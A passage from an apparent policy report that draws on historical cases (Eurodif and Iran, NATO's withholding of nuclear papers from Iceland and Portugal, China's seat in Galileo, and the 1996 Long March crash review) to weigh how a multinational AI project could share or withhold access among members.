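Ukraine coped because it could buy enriched uranium elsewhere. In June 2026, Britain guaranteed a £210 million loan to support two years of supplies from Urenco, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *United Kingdom provides GBP 210 million guarantee ensure stable nuclear fuel supplies* (2026). If a joint AI project were the only frontier developer, its members would have no other supplier.

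### How much Eurodif explains about Iran's enrichment

Iranian officials have used Eurodif to argue that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must make its own fuel. The argument has some force, because Iran lent a large sum, waited more than a decade to recover it, and got no uranium even though it still owned shares. If this experience drove Iran to enrich uranium, then France protected its own enrichment technology but encouraged Iran to acquire a different one.

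The dates make that unlikely as the main explanation. Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that its centrifuge programme had begun in 1985. According to Arms Control Today, Iran demanded uranium from Eurodif, and France refused, only around the time of the 1991 settlement, so the refusal cannot have caused the decision to start the programme. The dispute over the loan, which began in 1979, may have contributed, but Iran had started it by cancelling its contracts.

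Iran also had other reasons. Iraq invaded in 1980 and used chemical weapons against Iranian troops, while Iran had almost no allies. The Stimson analysis links Iran's decision to approach Khan's network with its fear that Iraq would build a nuclear weapon. Iran's share in Eurodif would not have eased that fear, even if France had delivered all the fuel on time.

Iran had wanted to make its own nuclear fuel even earlier, under the Shah, who was on good terms with his suppliers. The United States persuaded him to import fuel instead. Sina Azodi, a specialist on Iran at George Washington University, told the Stimson Center that Iran insists on enrichment because of "historical reasons and nationalism". He said the historical reasons include foreign suppliers' refusal to provide fuel, and that Iranians see enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and dignity.

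A search for reliable fuel does not fully explain Iran's conduct either. Iran hid the centrifuge programme from inspectors for about eighteen years, and inspectors have found uranium particles that they link to suspected weapons research, which Iran dropped in 2003. Its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, started up in 2011 with Russian fuel, so Iran was willing to depend on a foreign supplier when it had to. Iran also needed the Khan network's help, not just a grievance over Eurodif, to get a working centrifuge.

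The Eurodif dispute probably helps explain Iran's response to Russia's offer in 2005. Russia proposed that Iran again own part of an enrichment company abroad without controlling the technology, and Iranian negotiators could point to the earlier dispute, which made the offer easier to reject. But Iran might well have rejected it anyway, because it had spent years building its own centrifuges and would have had to stop using them.

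### Why the stakes were weak inducements

A stake without access to the technology can satisfy a state that trusts the host. Belgium and Spain stayed in Eurodif for decades and never built enrichment plants of their own. They had little reason to expect France to cut them off, and they could have bought enriched uranium from Urenco or the United States if it did.

A rival wants its own capability largely as insurance against a quarrel with the host. But during a quarrel the host can stop deliveries and freeze dividends, so the stake loses its value just when the rival needs the insurance. Iran was left with shares it could not use. It matters little to a prospective member that Iran broke its contract first, or that sanctions responded to Iran's nuclear programme, because the member will want to know what it would have left after any serious dispute.

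More equity would not solve this problem, because equity has little to do with supply. Kazakhstan sold its half of a separate enrichment company to its Russian partner but kept a single share, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). That share preserved its right to enrichment services on terms already agreed, while the rest were worth about $100 million, as AKIpress' *Kazatomprom seeks to sell 50% of shares to Russia* (2020) reports. A joint AI project could likewise guarantee a member's use of its models by contract, regardless of how many shares the member holds. But the member would still depend on the host to honour the contract.

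It also matters which side delivers first. Iran lent its money years before the first uranium was due, and France held that money when the dispute began. A state that shuts down its own frontier programme in return for future access to a joint model would also be delivering first. It could ask the host to place money or computing equipment in a third country, which would hand them to the state if the host cut off its access without the board's approval.

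Since 2011 Russia has kept 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk under IAEA control, to supply countries that cannot buy fuel for political reasons. The reserve is on Russian soil, so a buyer has to trust Russia to let the uranium leave. The IAEA later set up its own fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which has operated since 2019 with uranium from French and Kazakh suppliers.

For AI, the equivalent would be to keep a sealed copy of the model's weights in a third country instead of on the member's own territory. After a cut-off, the member's hospitals and ministries could keep using that copy while the governments negotiated. The host would take a larger risk than Russia does with its uranium, since the seal might fail.

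## What NATO withheld from allies it doubted

NATO's members had to agree on how to fight a nuclear war, so they needed much more information than Eurodif's owners, who had to agree on budgets and deliveries. From the mid-1950s the United States told its allies a good deal about how it might use nuclear weapons, but kept from most of them how to build one. After ministers whom the Americans regarded as friends of Moscow entered the governments of Iceland in 1956 and Portugal in 1974, NATO began to withhold planning papers from those two allies as well.

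### Design and use

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped nearly all sharing of atomic secrets with other countries, even Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. This became awkward once American generals planned to defend Western Europe with atomic weapons, because the European officers who would fight beside them could not find out what those weapons did. Congress replaced the law in 1954.

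Under the 1954 Act, Restricted Data is information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and generating energy from that material. If an item mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the officials responsible for atomic energy and for defence can jointly move it into a second category, Formerly Restricted Data. Typical examples are the number and location of stockpiled weapons. Despite the name, the item stays secret, and the government still needs a special agreement to share it with another country.

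With such an agreement, the Defense Department could tell allies what they needed to draw up defence plans, train their forces and judge what an enemy's atomic weapons could do. It could not share information about a weapon's design or manufacture, except for outward features such as its size, weight and explosive yield. An air force needs these details to work out whether its aircraft can carry a bomb and how far away they must be when it explodes.

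American officials could share even the outward features only if they judged that doing so would reveal nothing important about the nuclear parts. For example, someone who knows a bomb's weight and yield can work out how efficient it is.

In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share design information too, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons. In practice this meant Britain, which already knew more about nuclear weapons than any other ally and had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before.

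NATO's members signed an agreement on atomic information in 1955 and a broader one in 1964, which also covered the information allies needed to build aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads. Papers containing this information are marked ATOMAL, and readers need both a clearance and a reason to see them. The United States decides what its allies need, so the agreements don't entitle a member to any particular paper.

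The division between design and use suited an alliance that worried about its own members building bombs. It did much less to prevent leaks to the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and had more to gain from NATO's war plans than from another weapon design. The rules let allies see the papers that would have been most useful to leak. A joint AI project that withheld knowledge that confers capability but shared what members need to govern would have the same gap if a member wanted to exploit the project's plans or weak points instead of copying its models.

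### A committee instead of shared ownership

In the early 1960s the United States offered its allies part-ownership of nuclear weapons. Under the plan for a Multilateral Force, several countries would have paid for 25 ships carrying 200 missiles. The ships would have had crews of mixed nationality, and the United States could have vetoed any firing. The main purpose was to satisfy West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons but wanted a say in how NATO used them. The plan had little support in Britain and France, and the Soviet Union objected to anything that brought Germans closer to control of nuclear weapons. By the end of 1964 the United States had stopped pressing for it.

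NATO settled for a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, which its defence ministers agreed to create in December 1966. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had been a major advocate for it, according to the encyclopedia article *NATO Nuclear Planning Group*. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, smaller allies took turns in the others until the late 1970s, and France stayed out.

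The group's ministers first met in April 1967. *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* records that they published a statement after every meeting from then until June 2007. The subjects included nuclear demolition charges, the allies' part in planning nuclear strikes, and the use of short-range nuclear weapons in defence. These mattered to West Germany because many of the weapons would have exploded on its soil. Its ministers could argue about when and where to use a warhead without knowing how it worked, but the decision to fire an American weapon remained with the American president.

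West Germany seems to have accepted the committee seat as a substitute for shared ownership. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and never built a bomb. But the several hundred thousand allied troops on its territory gave it a stronger reason than the seat to believe that its allies would defend it. A rival in a joint AI project would have no comparable protection.

### Iceland in 1956

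Iceland was a founding member of NATO but had no army. It mattered to the alliance because American forces at Keflavík airfield could patrol the North Atlantic and intercept Soviet bombers on their way to the United States. *Buttressing the West in the North* (Ingimundarson, 1999) describes how this arrangement nearly collapsed in 1956. That spring, every large party but one supported a parliamentary resolution calling for the troops to leave. After the June election, Hermann Jónasson, the leader of the farmers' party, formed a coalition that included the pro-Soviet Socialists, making it the first NATO government with such ministers.

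At American request, NATO headquarters immediately stopped sending confidential papers to Iceland, in case they reached the Socialists. The other coalition parties demanded full access, arguing that ministers from the Socialists' bloc had no influence on foreign policy and were not allowed to read NATO papers. When NATO refused, again at American request, Jónasson threatened to leave the alliance "in one hour". NATO gave in at the end of September.

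The victory changed little about what Icelanders could read. Iceland had no adequate system for protecting classified information in the 1940s or 1950s, and Ingimundarson gives this as the reason it received no important military plans. The quarrel was therefore about less important papers and about whether NATO would treat Iceland as a full member. NATO could resume deliveries because they revealed very little, and Jónasson could say he had defended the country's rights.

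Iceland could hardly object to plans it had never seen, and some of them might have mattered to it a great deal. In 1948, the year before Iceland joined NATO, American planners intended to occupy the island as soon as a war began, with or without its government's consent. The government had no precise knowledge of this. In the early 1950s the US Air Force pressed for a second airfield in Iceland and planned to strike back at the Soviet Union from there, although the defence agreement between the two countries ruled out offensive use.

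Money did more than documents to settle the dispute over the base. In October 1956 the United States offered a $5 million loan for a hydroelectric plant, provided that the plant also supplied the base with power. After the Soviet invasion of Hungary that November, Iceland agreed to let the troops stay. Its pro-Soviet ministers were still in the cabinet, so the supposed security risk remained when relations improved.

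### Portugal's empty seat

Portuguese army officers overthrew their country's dictatorship in April 1974, and the Communist Party leader, Álvaro Cunhal, joined the provisional government that followed. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, made clear that the United States would not support Portugal while Communists held office.

NATO began by restricting which papers Portugal received. *Relações de Portugal com a NATO entre 1974 e 1976* (Direito, 2017) summarises a letter of 4 July from Joseph Luns, the alliance's secretary general, to the head of the Portuguese delegation. Luns proposed that he, the Portuguese and the Americans jointly examine how Portugal protected NATO documents. Until they reported, he would keep the ATOMAL papers and those marked COSMIC Top Secret, NATO's highest classification, in his own custody. Portugal would receive other classified papers only if they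 concerned it directly. He also advised Portugal to stay away from the Nuclear Planning Group, where its seat would remain open until the report allowed it to return.

Accounts differ on whether Portugal then left the group or NATO pushed it out. On 2 November the new president, General Francisco da Costa Gomes, instructed his ambassador to withdraw, as if by Portugal's own choice. An American cable sent five days later reports him saying that Portugal would stay out of nuclear work until its security system met NATO's standards. The cable appears, in Portuguese, in Revolução e Democracia's *A Revolução Portuguesa no WikiLeaks* (2015), a blog post openly hostile to American policy. Vítor Alves, a minister touring European capitals that month, denied that Portugal had been excluded. He said the group had merely postponed a meeting in Rome, according to *Um envolvimento de “baixa intensidade”*,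 a thesis chapter on American policy towards the revolution.

American officials were blunter in a private memo to Kissinger in March 1975, *Telegram 61177/Tosec 726 From the Department of State*, where they wrote that NATO had cut off Portugal's access to COSMIC and nuclear papers "at US initiative". This account is more reliable, because the officials had no need to spare Portuguese feelings, and Luns had advised Portugal to stay away four months before Costa Gomes withdrew it. Costa Gomes agreed to the exclusion after the Americans had already arranged it.

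The other allies were reluctant. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that the group hold innocuous meetings for a while instead of confronting Portugal. Portugal would have kept its seat, but the other members would have had to discuss nuclear plans somewhere else or not at all. According to Direito, other members also disliked the American solution because the group was supposed to stand for consultation and consensus.

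In December Costa Gomes told the French newspaper *Le Monde* that Portugal, as a small and peaceful power, had no interest at all in NATO's nuclear affairs, but that it would be offensive if NATO kept withholding its documents from Portugal. By April 1975 the restrictions were narrower than those Luns had first proposed. An American telegram reported that Portugal was receiving all secret information except the COSMIC Top Secret and ATOMAL papers, because Luns thought anything stricter would be counterproductive.

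The nuclear restriction also kept Portugal out of a military exercise. NATO had planned WINTEX 75, held in March 1975, as an exercise in conventional war. According to a Portuguese note written that May, American pressure led NATO to add nuclear weapons to the scenario without first consulting the Portuguese delegation, and this ruled Portugal out. The note calls this manipulation. NATO may have had military reasons for the change, and the note gives only the Portuguese side. But whoever sets the agenda can use a narrow restriction to exclude a member from a whole meeting, by adding a secret item to one the member could otherwise have attended.

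The end of the exclusion is harder to date. Moderate officers defeated a radical revolt in November 1975, and an elected government took office the following July. Direito cites one historian's judgement that Portugal's difficulties with NATO eased only from November 1976. That date refers to relations in general, so Portugal may have regained access to nuclear papers earlier or later.

### Keeping NATO business from the cabinet

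In Brussels in late May 1975, President Ford told the Portuguese prime minister, Vasco Gonçalves, that the Communists in his cabinet were a problem for NATO. Gonçalves answered that the cabinet did not handle NATO business. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he explained that Portugal's president was also chief of the joint staff, and that NATO and military matters went through him and were "run outside the provisional government". A Council of the Revolution, made up entirely of officers, had the final say. He added that the Communists had never raised any problem about this.

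Ford was not reassured and repeated that NATO could not be strong with Communists in it. Kissinger said the system was more complex than anything he had studied as a political scientist. He asked why there was pressure to bring Communists into the cabinet if, as Gonçalves claimed, the officers' movement contained none.

The Americans had good reason to be sceptical. They had been told that Gonçalves was a Communist, and until February he had run the defence ministry as well as the government. In a March memo, they described the new council as having "a decidedly leftist coloration". So even if NATO papers bypassed the cabinet, they would have gone to officers whom the Americans distrusted about as much.

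A narrower version of the arrangement may have worked. Direito concludes that, after some early suspicion, the United States dealt with Costa Gomes alone on sensitive NATO matters. But in January 1975 Frank Carlucci, the new American ambassador, had reported that the United States could not count on Costa Gomes to stand up to Cunhal.

Iceland's government had made a similar claim in 1956, when it said its pro-Soviet ministers did not read NATO papers. NATO rejected that assurance and then resumed deliveries under threat, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the arrangement in Reykjavík worked. Neither government seems to have offered outsiders a way to check its claim.

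### Hungary and other recent cases

The most prominent recent case concerns Hungary, which belongs to both NATO and the European Union. In March 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had regularly phoned his Russian counterpart during breaks in EU meetings to describe the discussions. Szijjártó dismissed the report as fake news. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wrote that he had long suspected this, and that it was one reason he spoke at leaders' meetings only when strictly necessary. *Politico* reported that governments were limiting the confidential material they shared with Hungary and doing more diplomacy in smaller groups.

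Governments have also held back information from the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they now sometimes chose not to share information with their American counterparts. A few weeks later CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to take part in American strikes it believed were illegal. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false.

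In the Caribbean case, the worry was how the United States would use the information, not that it might leak. The other members of a joint AI project could react the same way if they thought the host was misusing the models. Even with no power over the project's computers, they could stop reporting faults they had found or data about how their own agencies used the system.

These recent cases are harder to establish than the older ones. The Hungarian and British reports relied largely on unnamed officials, and a government that quietly shares less has no reason to publish a list of what it has withheld. Historians could reconstruct the Portuguese case because the American papers became public decades later.

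### What each method costs

A formal cut-off is the easiest method to enforce, and the member knows that information is being withheld. But it gives the member a grievance and a reason to retaliate. The officials who wrote to Kissinger in March 1975 feared that further restrictions might provoke Portugal to obstruct NATO's work or leave altogether. They added that judging an ally by its domestic politics would be "a new and uncomfortable role", although NATO had done that to Iceland 19 years earlier.

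Cutting off a member also leaves it with everything it already has. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, later wrote that Portuguese Communists had delivered a truckload of the old regime's secret police files to the Soviet embassy in Lisbon. Luns could hold back new NATO papers but not control what was already in Portuguese archives. An AI project that lost confidence in a member after five years would likewise have no control over the board papers that member had already received.

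Sending a member fewer or less detailed papers without telling it avoids a confrontation, but the member may then vote for things it would have opposed if it had seen the full papers. If it finds out, it will have reason to doubt every paper it has received, including the complete ones. Holding back in meetings also keeps information from the other members. When Tusk says less because he thinks a Hungarian minister may repeat his words, none of the leaders in the room hears what he would otherwise have said.

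Smaller groups let trusted members talk freely, but they also shut out countries that nobody suspects. In 1975, Kissinger approved high-level talks about Portugal with Britain, West Germany and France, and possibly Italy, Luns and NATO's longest-serving ambassador, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 607/Secto 437 From the Consulate in Jerusalem*. Norway and the Netherlands, both loyal allies, were not included. The March memo predicted a "major proliferation of informal subgroups", which would weaken NATO's institutions whether Portugal was a full or a partial member. A joint AI board might end up approving decisions that a few members had already made.

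Routing papers around certain ministers lets a country keep its place while limiting who can read them. The arrangement burdens that country's own government, because ministers share responsibility for commitments they cannot examine. In Portugal it also left soldiers in control of the country's dealings with the alliance while the Americans were urging it to become a democracy. Other members have to trust the country to keep the papers on the agreed route, and they have little means of checking.

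Routing papers to trusted officials would be of little use with a rival state. In Iceland and Portugal, the Americans distrusted some ministers and officers but were willing to deal with others in the same government. If the United States distrusted China's leadership as a whole, it would gain nothing from an assurance that papers would go only to a particular Chinese ministry. The other methods could work against a rival, but the project would have to use them from the start and probably permanently, whereas NATO could treat Portugal's exclusion as temporary.

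On 27 March 1975 Kissinger told Ford that the United States would probably have to drive Portugal out of NATO whatever happened there, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Portugal, 1973–1976*. The North Atlantic Treaty contains no procedure for expelling or suspending a member, so the Americans would have had to make Portugal want to leave. Kissinger's own officials had warned that leaving would free Portugal from the restraint that even an awkward member accepts. The United States also wanted to keep its air base in the Portuguese Azores. Portugal was still a member when the moderates won in November 1975, so they could repair relations with the alliance without having to rejoin it.

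The founders of a joint AI project could improve on NATO by setting out in their founding agreement how a member's access can be suspended. They could start from Luns's letter, which listed the papers he would withhold, kept Portugal's seat open, and made Portugal's return depend on a review of its document security. But Luns set no deadline, and the Americans, who had asked for the restrictions, were to help carry out the review. A fairer procedure would end the suspension after a fixed period unless the board renewed it, and would not let either the host or the suspended member choose the reviewers alone.

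## China's paid place in Europe's Galileo satellite project

In 2003 the European Union invited China to invest in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation project, but kept the encrypted signal for governments out of the deal. The EU decided what to withhold before it offered China a seat, whereas NATO cut back what Iceland and Portugal could read after both had taken their seats. China already had its own navigation programme, unlike Iran and Ukraine, which had no enrichment plants when they bought into Eurodif and Angarsk. A Chinese state body was then a voting member of a Galileo board in Brussels for a little over two years.

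### The signal reserved for governments

A navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time. A receiver picks up at least four satellites, measures how long each signal took to arrive, and calculates its position from the distances. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so even a tiny clock error makes the calculated position wrong.

Europe designed Galileo as a civilian counterpart to two military systems, the American GPS and the Russian GLONASS. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) describes five services from a planned 30 satellites. The basic service is free to everyone. The Public Regulated Service (PRS) is encrypted, and governments control access to it. Its users are mainly emergency services, security forces and the military. An enemy without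 the keys cannot use the signal or easily fake it.

A state can vote on Galileo's budget or help choose a contractor without knowing the encryption keys, but it may find the business plan harder to judge. SpaceNews reported in 2006 that the companies negotiating to run Galileo expected about 20% of its revenue to come from the PRS, while the auditors put the expected share at about a third. An investor barred from the PRS would have had to accept much of that expected income without being able to check it.

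### What China's agreement covered

China, the EU and its member states signed their agreement on 30 October 2003. A draft from earlier that month, the Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003), covers research, manufacturing, training, standards and radio frequencies. It leaves the PRS (Galileo's government service), the system's security features, its critical controls and any exchange of classified information to a separate agreement. The EU then replaced the page containing these exclusions, according to Times Higher Education's *Corrigendum for the Finalised Text of the Cooperation Agreement* (2003), so the signed wording may have been stricter. According to the European Economic and Social Committee's *GALILEO programme* (2006), Galileo's agreements with outside countries explicitly exclude cooperation on the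 PRS.

China agreed to invest about €200 million, but it would spend almost all of it at home, on Galileo ground installations and on building up its own navigation industry. According to SpaceNews, its cash deposit with the project was €5 million. The total China eventually paid is unclear. In 2006 the committee listed contributions of €580 million from all members, while the European Court of Auditors (2013), in its *Report on the annual accounts of the Galileo Joint Undertaking*, gives subscribed capital of €710 million, of which the members later cancelled €82 million. The accounts do not break these sums down by member.

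The treaty was slow to take effect. The UK government's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007) still marked it as not in force in August 2007, and the Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank, shows that Ireland ratified it only in 2012. China's seat depended on a separate contract, which its National Remote Sensing Centre signed in October 2004.

The agreement did not require China to stop work on BeiDou, its own navigation system, and its preamble recognises the "advanced state" of China's work in the field. China could therefore learn from Galileo while building a competitor, and would still have its own programme if the partnership failed. A member of a joint AI project that had stopped its own frontier work would not have a programme to fall back on.

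### A vote on a supervised board

China's seat was in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, a temporary body. According to Times Higher Education's *Proposed Council Regulation amending the Statutes of the Galileo Joint Undertaking* (2006), its main tasks were to direct research and development, most of which the European Space Agency (ESA) carried out, and to run the competition to choose a company to deploy and operate the satellites.

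The members sat on an Administrative Board. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 876/2002* (2002) sets out the board's powers, which included appointing the director and approving the budget, the development plan and the cost estimates. Members had votes in proportion to their contributions, except that the European Commission and ESA had equal shares of at least 40% each. China's contribution of €5 million was less than 1% of the total in 2006.

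The Commission and ESA could pass anything they agreed on. If they disagreed, China and Israel, which had also paid €5 million, could in theory decide an ordinary vote. But a significant change to the programme needed 75% of the votes, and therefore the support of both founders.

The EU also set up a Supervisory Board, made up of its member states and the Commission, to oversee the arrangement. This board received every document for an Administrative Board meeting at least 15 days beforehand and made its own decision on each item. The Commission then had to do everything it could to make the Administrative Board follow that decision. A Security Board with the same membership dealt with security. China had no seat on either board, so its representative on the Administrative Board voted on matters that European governments had already settled among themselves.

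A joint AI project could copy this structure, letting a rival vote on budgets and schedules while the other members discussed security separately. NATO's members did something similar through informal groups, but the EU set out its arrangement in a published regulation that China could read before joining. The drawback of publishing the rules is that a rival would also see in advance how little influence its vote would give it.

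### The successor had no seat for China

The EU had set up the Joint Undertaking to last only four years. In July 2004, three months before China joined, the EU created a permanent body, the Galileo Supervisory Authority, to own the system. Its board would have one representative from each EU country and one from the Commission. Outside countries could take part if they reached an agreement with the EU, so China may have hoped to negotiate a place later.

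The Joint Undertaking was due to last until development was finished. Development fell about two years behind, but the EU still decided to close the Joint Undertaking at the end of 2006 and hand its tasks to the Supervisory Authority. In June 2006 European transport ministers discussed what to do about China. An official told SpaceNews that Europe wanted a relationship with the Chinese, "but we cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority". Because the Authority would have some oversight of the Public Regulated Service, a Chinese seat on it was harder to accept than one on the Joint Undertaking's board.

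The European Economic and Social Committee found that member states differed over how much to offer outside countries. Some opposed giving them any votes, and others worried about security. The committee suggested a separate forum where they could state their views on the Authority's decisions. It also thought Norway and Switzerland might get special treatment.

China had little to bargain with. ESA held that it owned the satellites built during development, and preferred to transfer them directly to the Authority so that foreign contributors would have no claim on them. According to the European Court of Auditors (2007), a dispute between the Authority and three of the old members (ESA, the Chinese centre and its Israeli counterpart) did delay the transfer of other assets, worth €65 million, until mid-2007. Officials expected to refund most of China's deposit. In their 2009 report, the auditors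 concluded that the closure had damaged relations with the Chinese and Israeli members.

China's seat was in an organisation that ceased to exist, so nobody had to expel China. The founders of a joint AI project would need to state whether a member's rights carry over to any successor organisation. Otherwise the host could remove a rival by reorganising the project after the rival had given up its own research.

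### What China gained, and by which route

The best-documented gain is a set of atomic clocks, which China bought through ordinary trade. Pascal Rochet, chief executive of the Swiss company Temex Neuchâtel Time, told SpaceNews in June 2006 that China had ordered 18 to 20 rubidium clocks. Temex was also making Galileo's clocks, but it had designed the Chinese ones in-house. They resembled a model it had developed in the 1990s for a Russian science satellite, and were about three times less accurate than Galileo's rubidium clocks. Rochet said that no embargo on China or on the technology barred the export.

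Temex also made a better clock, the passive hydrogen maser, for Galileo. ESA had paid for that design and owned it, so Temex could not export it without ESA's approval. China therefore did not get the better clock through its seat, and it could have ordered the inferior clocks without joining Galileo. Membership may have brought Chinese engineers into contact with Temex, but few companies make clocks for satellites, so China would probably have found Temex anyway.

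The order was also too small for a global system. Each Galileo satellite carries four clocks, and at that rate 20 clocks would equip only five satellites. Rochet guessed that China was planning 21 satellites, based on what the customer had told Temex about radiation. *Compass Chinese satnav or Galileo bluff* (2006) also describes the order as far too small. China had to make the rest of the clocks itself. Rochet understood that about 80 Chinese scientists had worked on atomic clocks for five or six years, and he expected them to match Temex's rubidium clocks within another three or four. BeiDou's newer satellites carry Chinese-made clocks, including hydrogen masers.

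The gains from membership are harder to measure. Several Chinese nationals worked at the Joint Undertaking in Brussels, and China's representative could vote on plans and cost estimates. Satellite Today's *Four Chinese Companies Unite To Represent China In Galileo Project* (2005) reports that four Chinese organisations formed a company to represent the country in the project. One of them, the Chinese Academy of Space Technology, also builds BeiDou satellites. According to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe* (2005), the Joint Undertaking's director met Chinese space managers in Beijing in June 2005 to discuss projects on satellites, ground equipment and applications. China was also due to supply search-and-rescue equipment for Galileo's first four test satellites.

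Engineers who supply part of a satellite have to learn how it connects to the rest and how the customer will test it. Some of that experience would have been useful for BeiDou, and the engineers could apply it without copying any documents. But there is no public evidence that China obtained the PRS encryption or the maser design through its seat.

*In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* describes a coordinated Chinese effort to collect foreign know-how and combine it with domestic innovation. It opens with technicians at a Belgian company who loaded the code for a new navigation system into their receivers and tested it over the holidays. A receiver maker would do this for any new system it wanted its products to work with, so this is another case of trade between companies.

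### A Chinese signal on Europe's frequencies

In the spring of 2006 Chinese officials told European officials that China would expand BeiDou into a global system, then known in English as Compass. They added that its encrypted military signal might use the same frequencies as the PRS, and perhaps those of the American military signal.

China's encrypted signal and Galileo's PRS could share a frequency without disrupting each other. But in a war, jamming the Chinese signal would also jam the PRS. France had earlier wanted the PRS to overlap the American military signal, which would have made it equally hard for the United States to jam Galileo. Europe dropped the idea after strong American objections, so European officials understood what China was proposing.

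Several of them suspected that China was using the threat to win access to the PRS. A shared frequency would also have made the PRS less attractive to government customers, and the companies hoping to run Galileo already needed €600 million a year in revenue. The 2003 agreement helped little because it committed both sides only to promote adequate frequencies for Galileo and BeiDou and to cooperate on interference.

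International rules on radio frequencies favour whoever registers a system and starts using it first. China launched its first Compass satellite into a medium orbit in April 2007. By Chinese accounts, engineers received its signal only hours before a seven-year deadline for using the frequencies ran out. Europe had Galileo test satellites in orbit by 2008 but launched the first satellites of the operational design only in 2011. China and Europe held talks for years, and their encrypted signals still occupy overlapping bands.

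### Britain after Brexit

Britain lost its place in the secure part of Galileo in very different circumstances, having helped found the project and contributed about £1.2 billion. The British company Surrey Satellite Technology had also supplied the navigation equipment for most of the satellites. In 2018, as Britain prepared to leave the EU, the European Commission began to exclude British companies from sensitive PRS contracts. Under rules Britain had helped make as a member, non-EU countries could negotiate to use the PRS signal, but their companies could not expect to do the security work.

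The British government argued that its armed forces could not rely on a signal whose security they had not helped to design. In November 2018 it gave up on using the PRS for defence and turned to plans for a British system, with £92 million for a study. It cancelled that programme in September 2020, when estimates of the full cost ran to several billion pounds.

Britain could cancel its own planned satellite navigation system because it still had the encrypted American GPS signal. Its engineers also remembered how they had built Galileo, so the EU could withhold only later designs and new keys. China had never had access to the PRS, Galileo's encrypted government signal, and could not count on an American military signal.

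### Would China have built BeiDou anyway?

Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, argues that once Europe had refused China full membership, China had no good reason to accept a minor role. The timing gives this some support. European officials heard about Compass, China's global system, in the same weeks that ministers were debating China's place in Galileo, and China's earlier system covered only its own region. *Compass Chinese satnav or Galileo bluff* raises the possibility that China was using Compass to get a larger part in Galileo. China finished Compass only after Europe had refused, so its completion does not prove that a better offer would have failed.

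China's satellite navigation programme, like Iran's centrifuge programme, began before the refusal that supposedly caused it. China put its first navigation satellites into orbit in 2000, and its claim to the frequencies dates from the same year, judging by the deadline its engineers met in 2007. According to the Chinese government, work on the second generation of BeiDou began in 2004, the year China took its seat in Brussels. The satellite launched in April 2007 must have been well advanced when the ministers met ten months earlier. China could have foreseen its exclusion once the EU created the Authority in July 2004, but that cannot explain the work it did before then.

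China also had a military reason to build BeiDou that no seat in Galileo would have removed. Chinese officials told the Europeans that China's interest in Galileo was commercial, while BeiDou was strategic. Even with full access to the PRS, Chinese forces would have depended on keys that Europe could change. Europe had built Galileo partly to avoid depending on GPS, and the auditors list an independent European capability among the project's original motives.

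Other countries' choices also suggest that exclusion was not the main cause. Israel lost the same kind of seat on the same day and built no constellation, though it is a much smaller country and a close American ally. Russia had never held a seat in Galileo, yet it decided to complete GLONASS around the same time, as *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* notes.

Exclusion may still have led China to build BeiDou faster, or to extend it worldwide sooner than planned. It also left China with less reason to keep its military signal away from Europe's. Offering China a larger role might have made the frequency negotiations easier for Europe, but it probably would not have persuaded China to give up BeiDou.

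## How rocket accident inquiries passed know-how to China

American rules in the 1990s let companies send satellites to China for launch but barred them from helping to improve the rockets. *China*, a report for the US Congress (Kan 2003), explains that the Long March rockets grew out of Chinese ballistic missiles. Advice on the rockets could therefore help the missiles too. The rules were hardest to follow after a crash, when the satellite's makers and insurers needed to know what had gone wrong. The inquiries that followed are a good test of whether a joint AI project could share its safety findings without giving away secrets.

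### The crash and the insurers' demand

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B took off on its first flight, tipped over before clearing the launch tower, and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. The crash destroyed a village and the rocket's cargo, Intelsat 708, a satellite the American company Loral had built for Intelsat. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. Intelsat had chosen the untested rocket at a reported price of $56 million, about half that of a European launch, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Disaster at Xichang*.

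The Cox Report (1999, available from GovInfo), by a US House select committee under Christopher Cox, is the fullest public account of what followed. China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launches, announced within two weeks that the fault lay in the inertial measurement unit, which tracks a rocket's orientation. Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures. In March they refused to cover another satellite awaiting launch without a final report on the crash and an independent review of the Chinese investigation.

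China Great Wall then asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and Germany's Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from other firms. The reviewers had no export licence, and no American government monitor attended their meetings.

China also owned part of Intelsat. By 1999 it held about 3% of the investment, including Hong Kong's share. But its engineers learned from the review because China had supplied the rocket, rather than through its stake.

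### What the reviewers told the Chinese engineers

The measurement unit contained a platform held in nested frames. Small motors turned the frames so that the platform kept its orientation while the rocket moved around it. Data radioed from the rocket showed that it had veered three times, in cycles of just over seven seconds. The Chinese engineers concluded that a broken wire to the inner frame's motor had repeatedly lost contact and reconnected.

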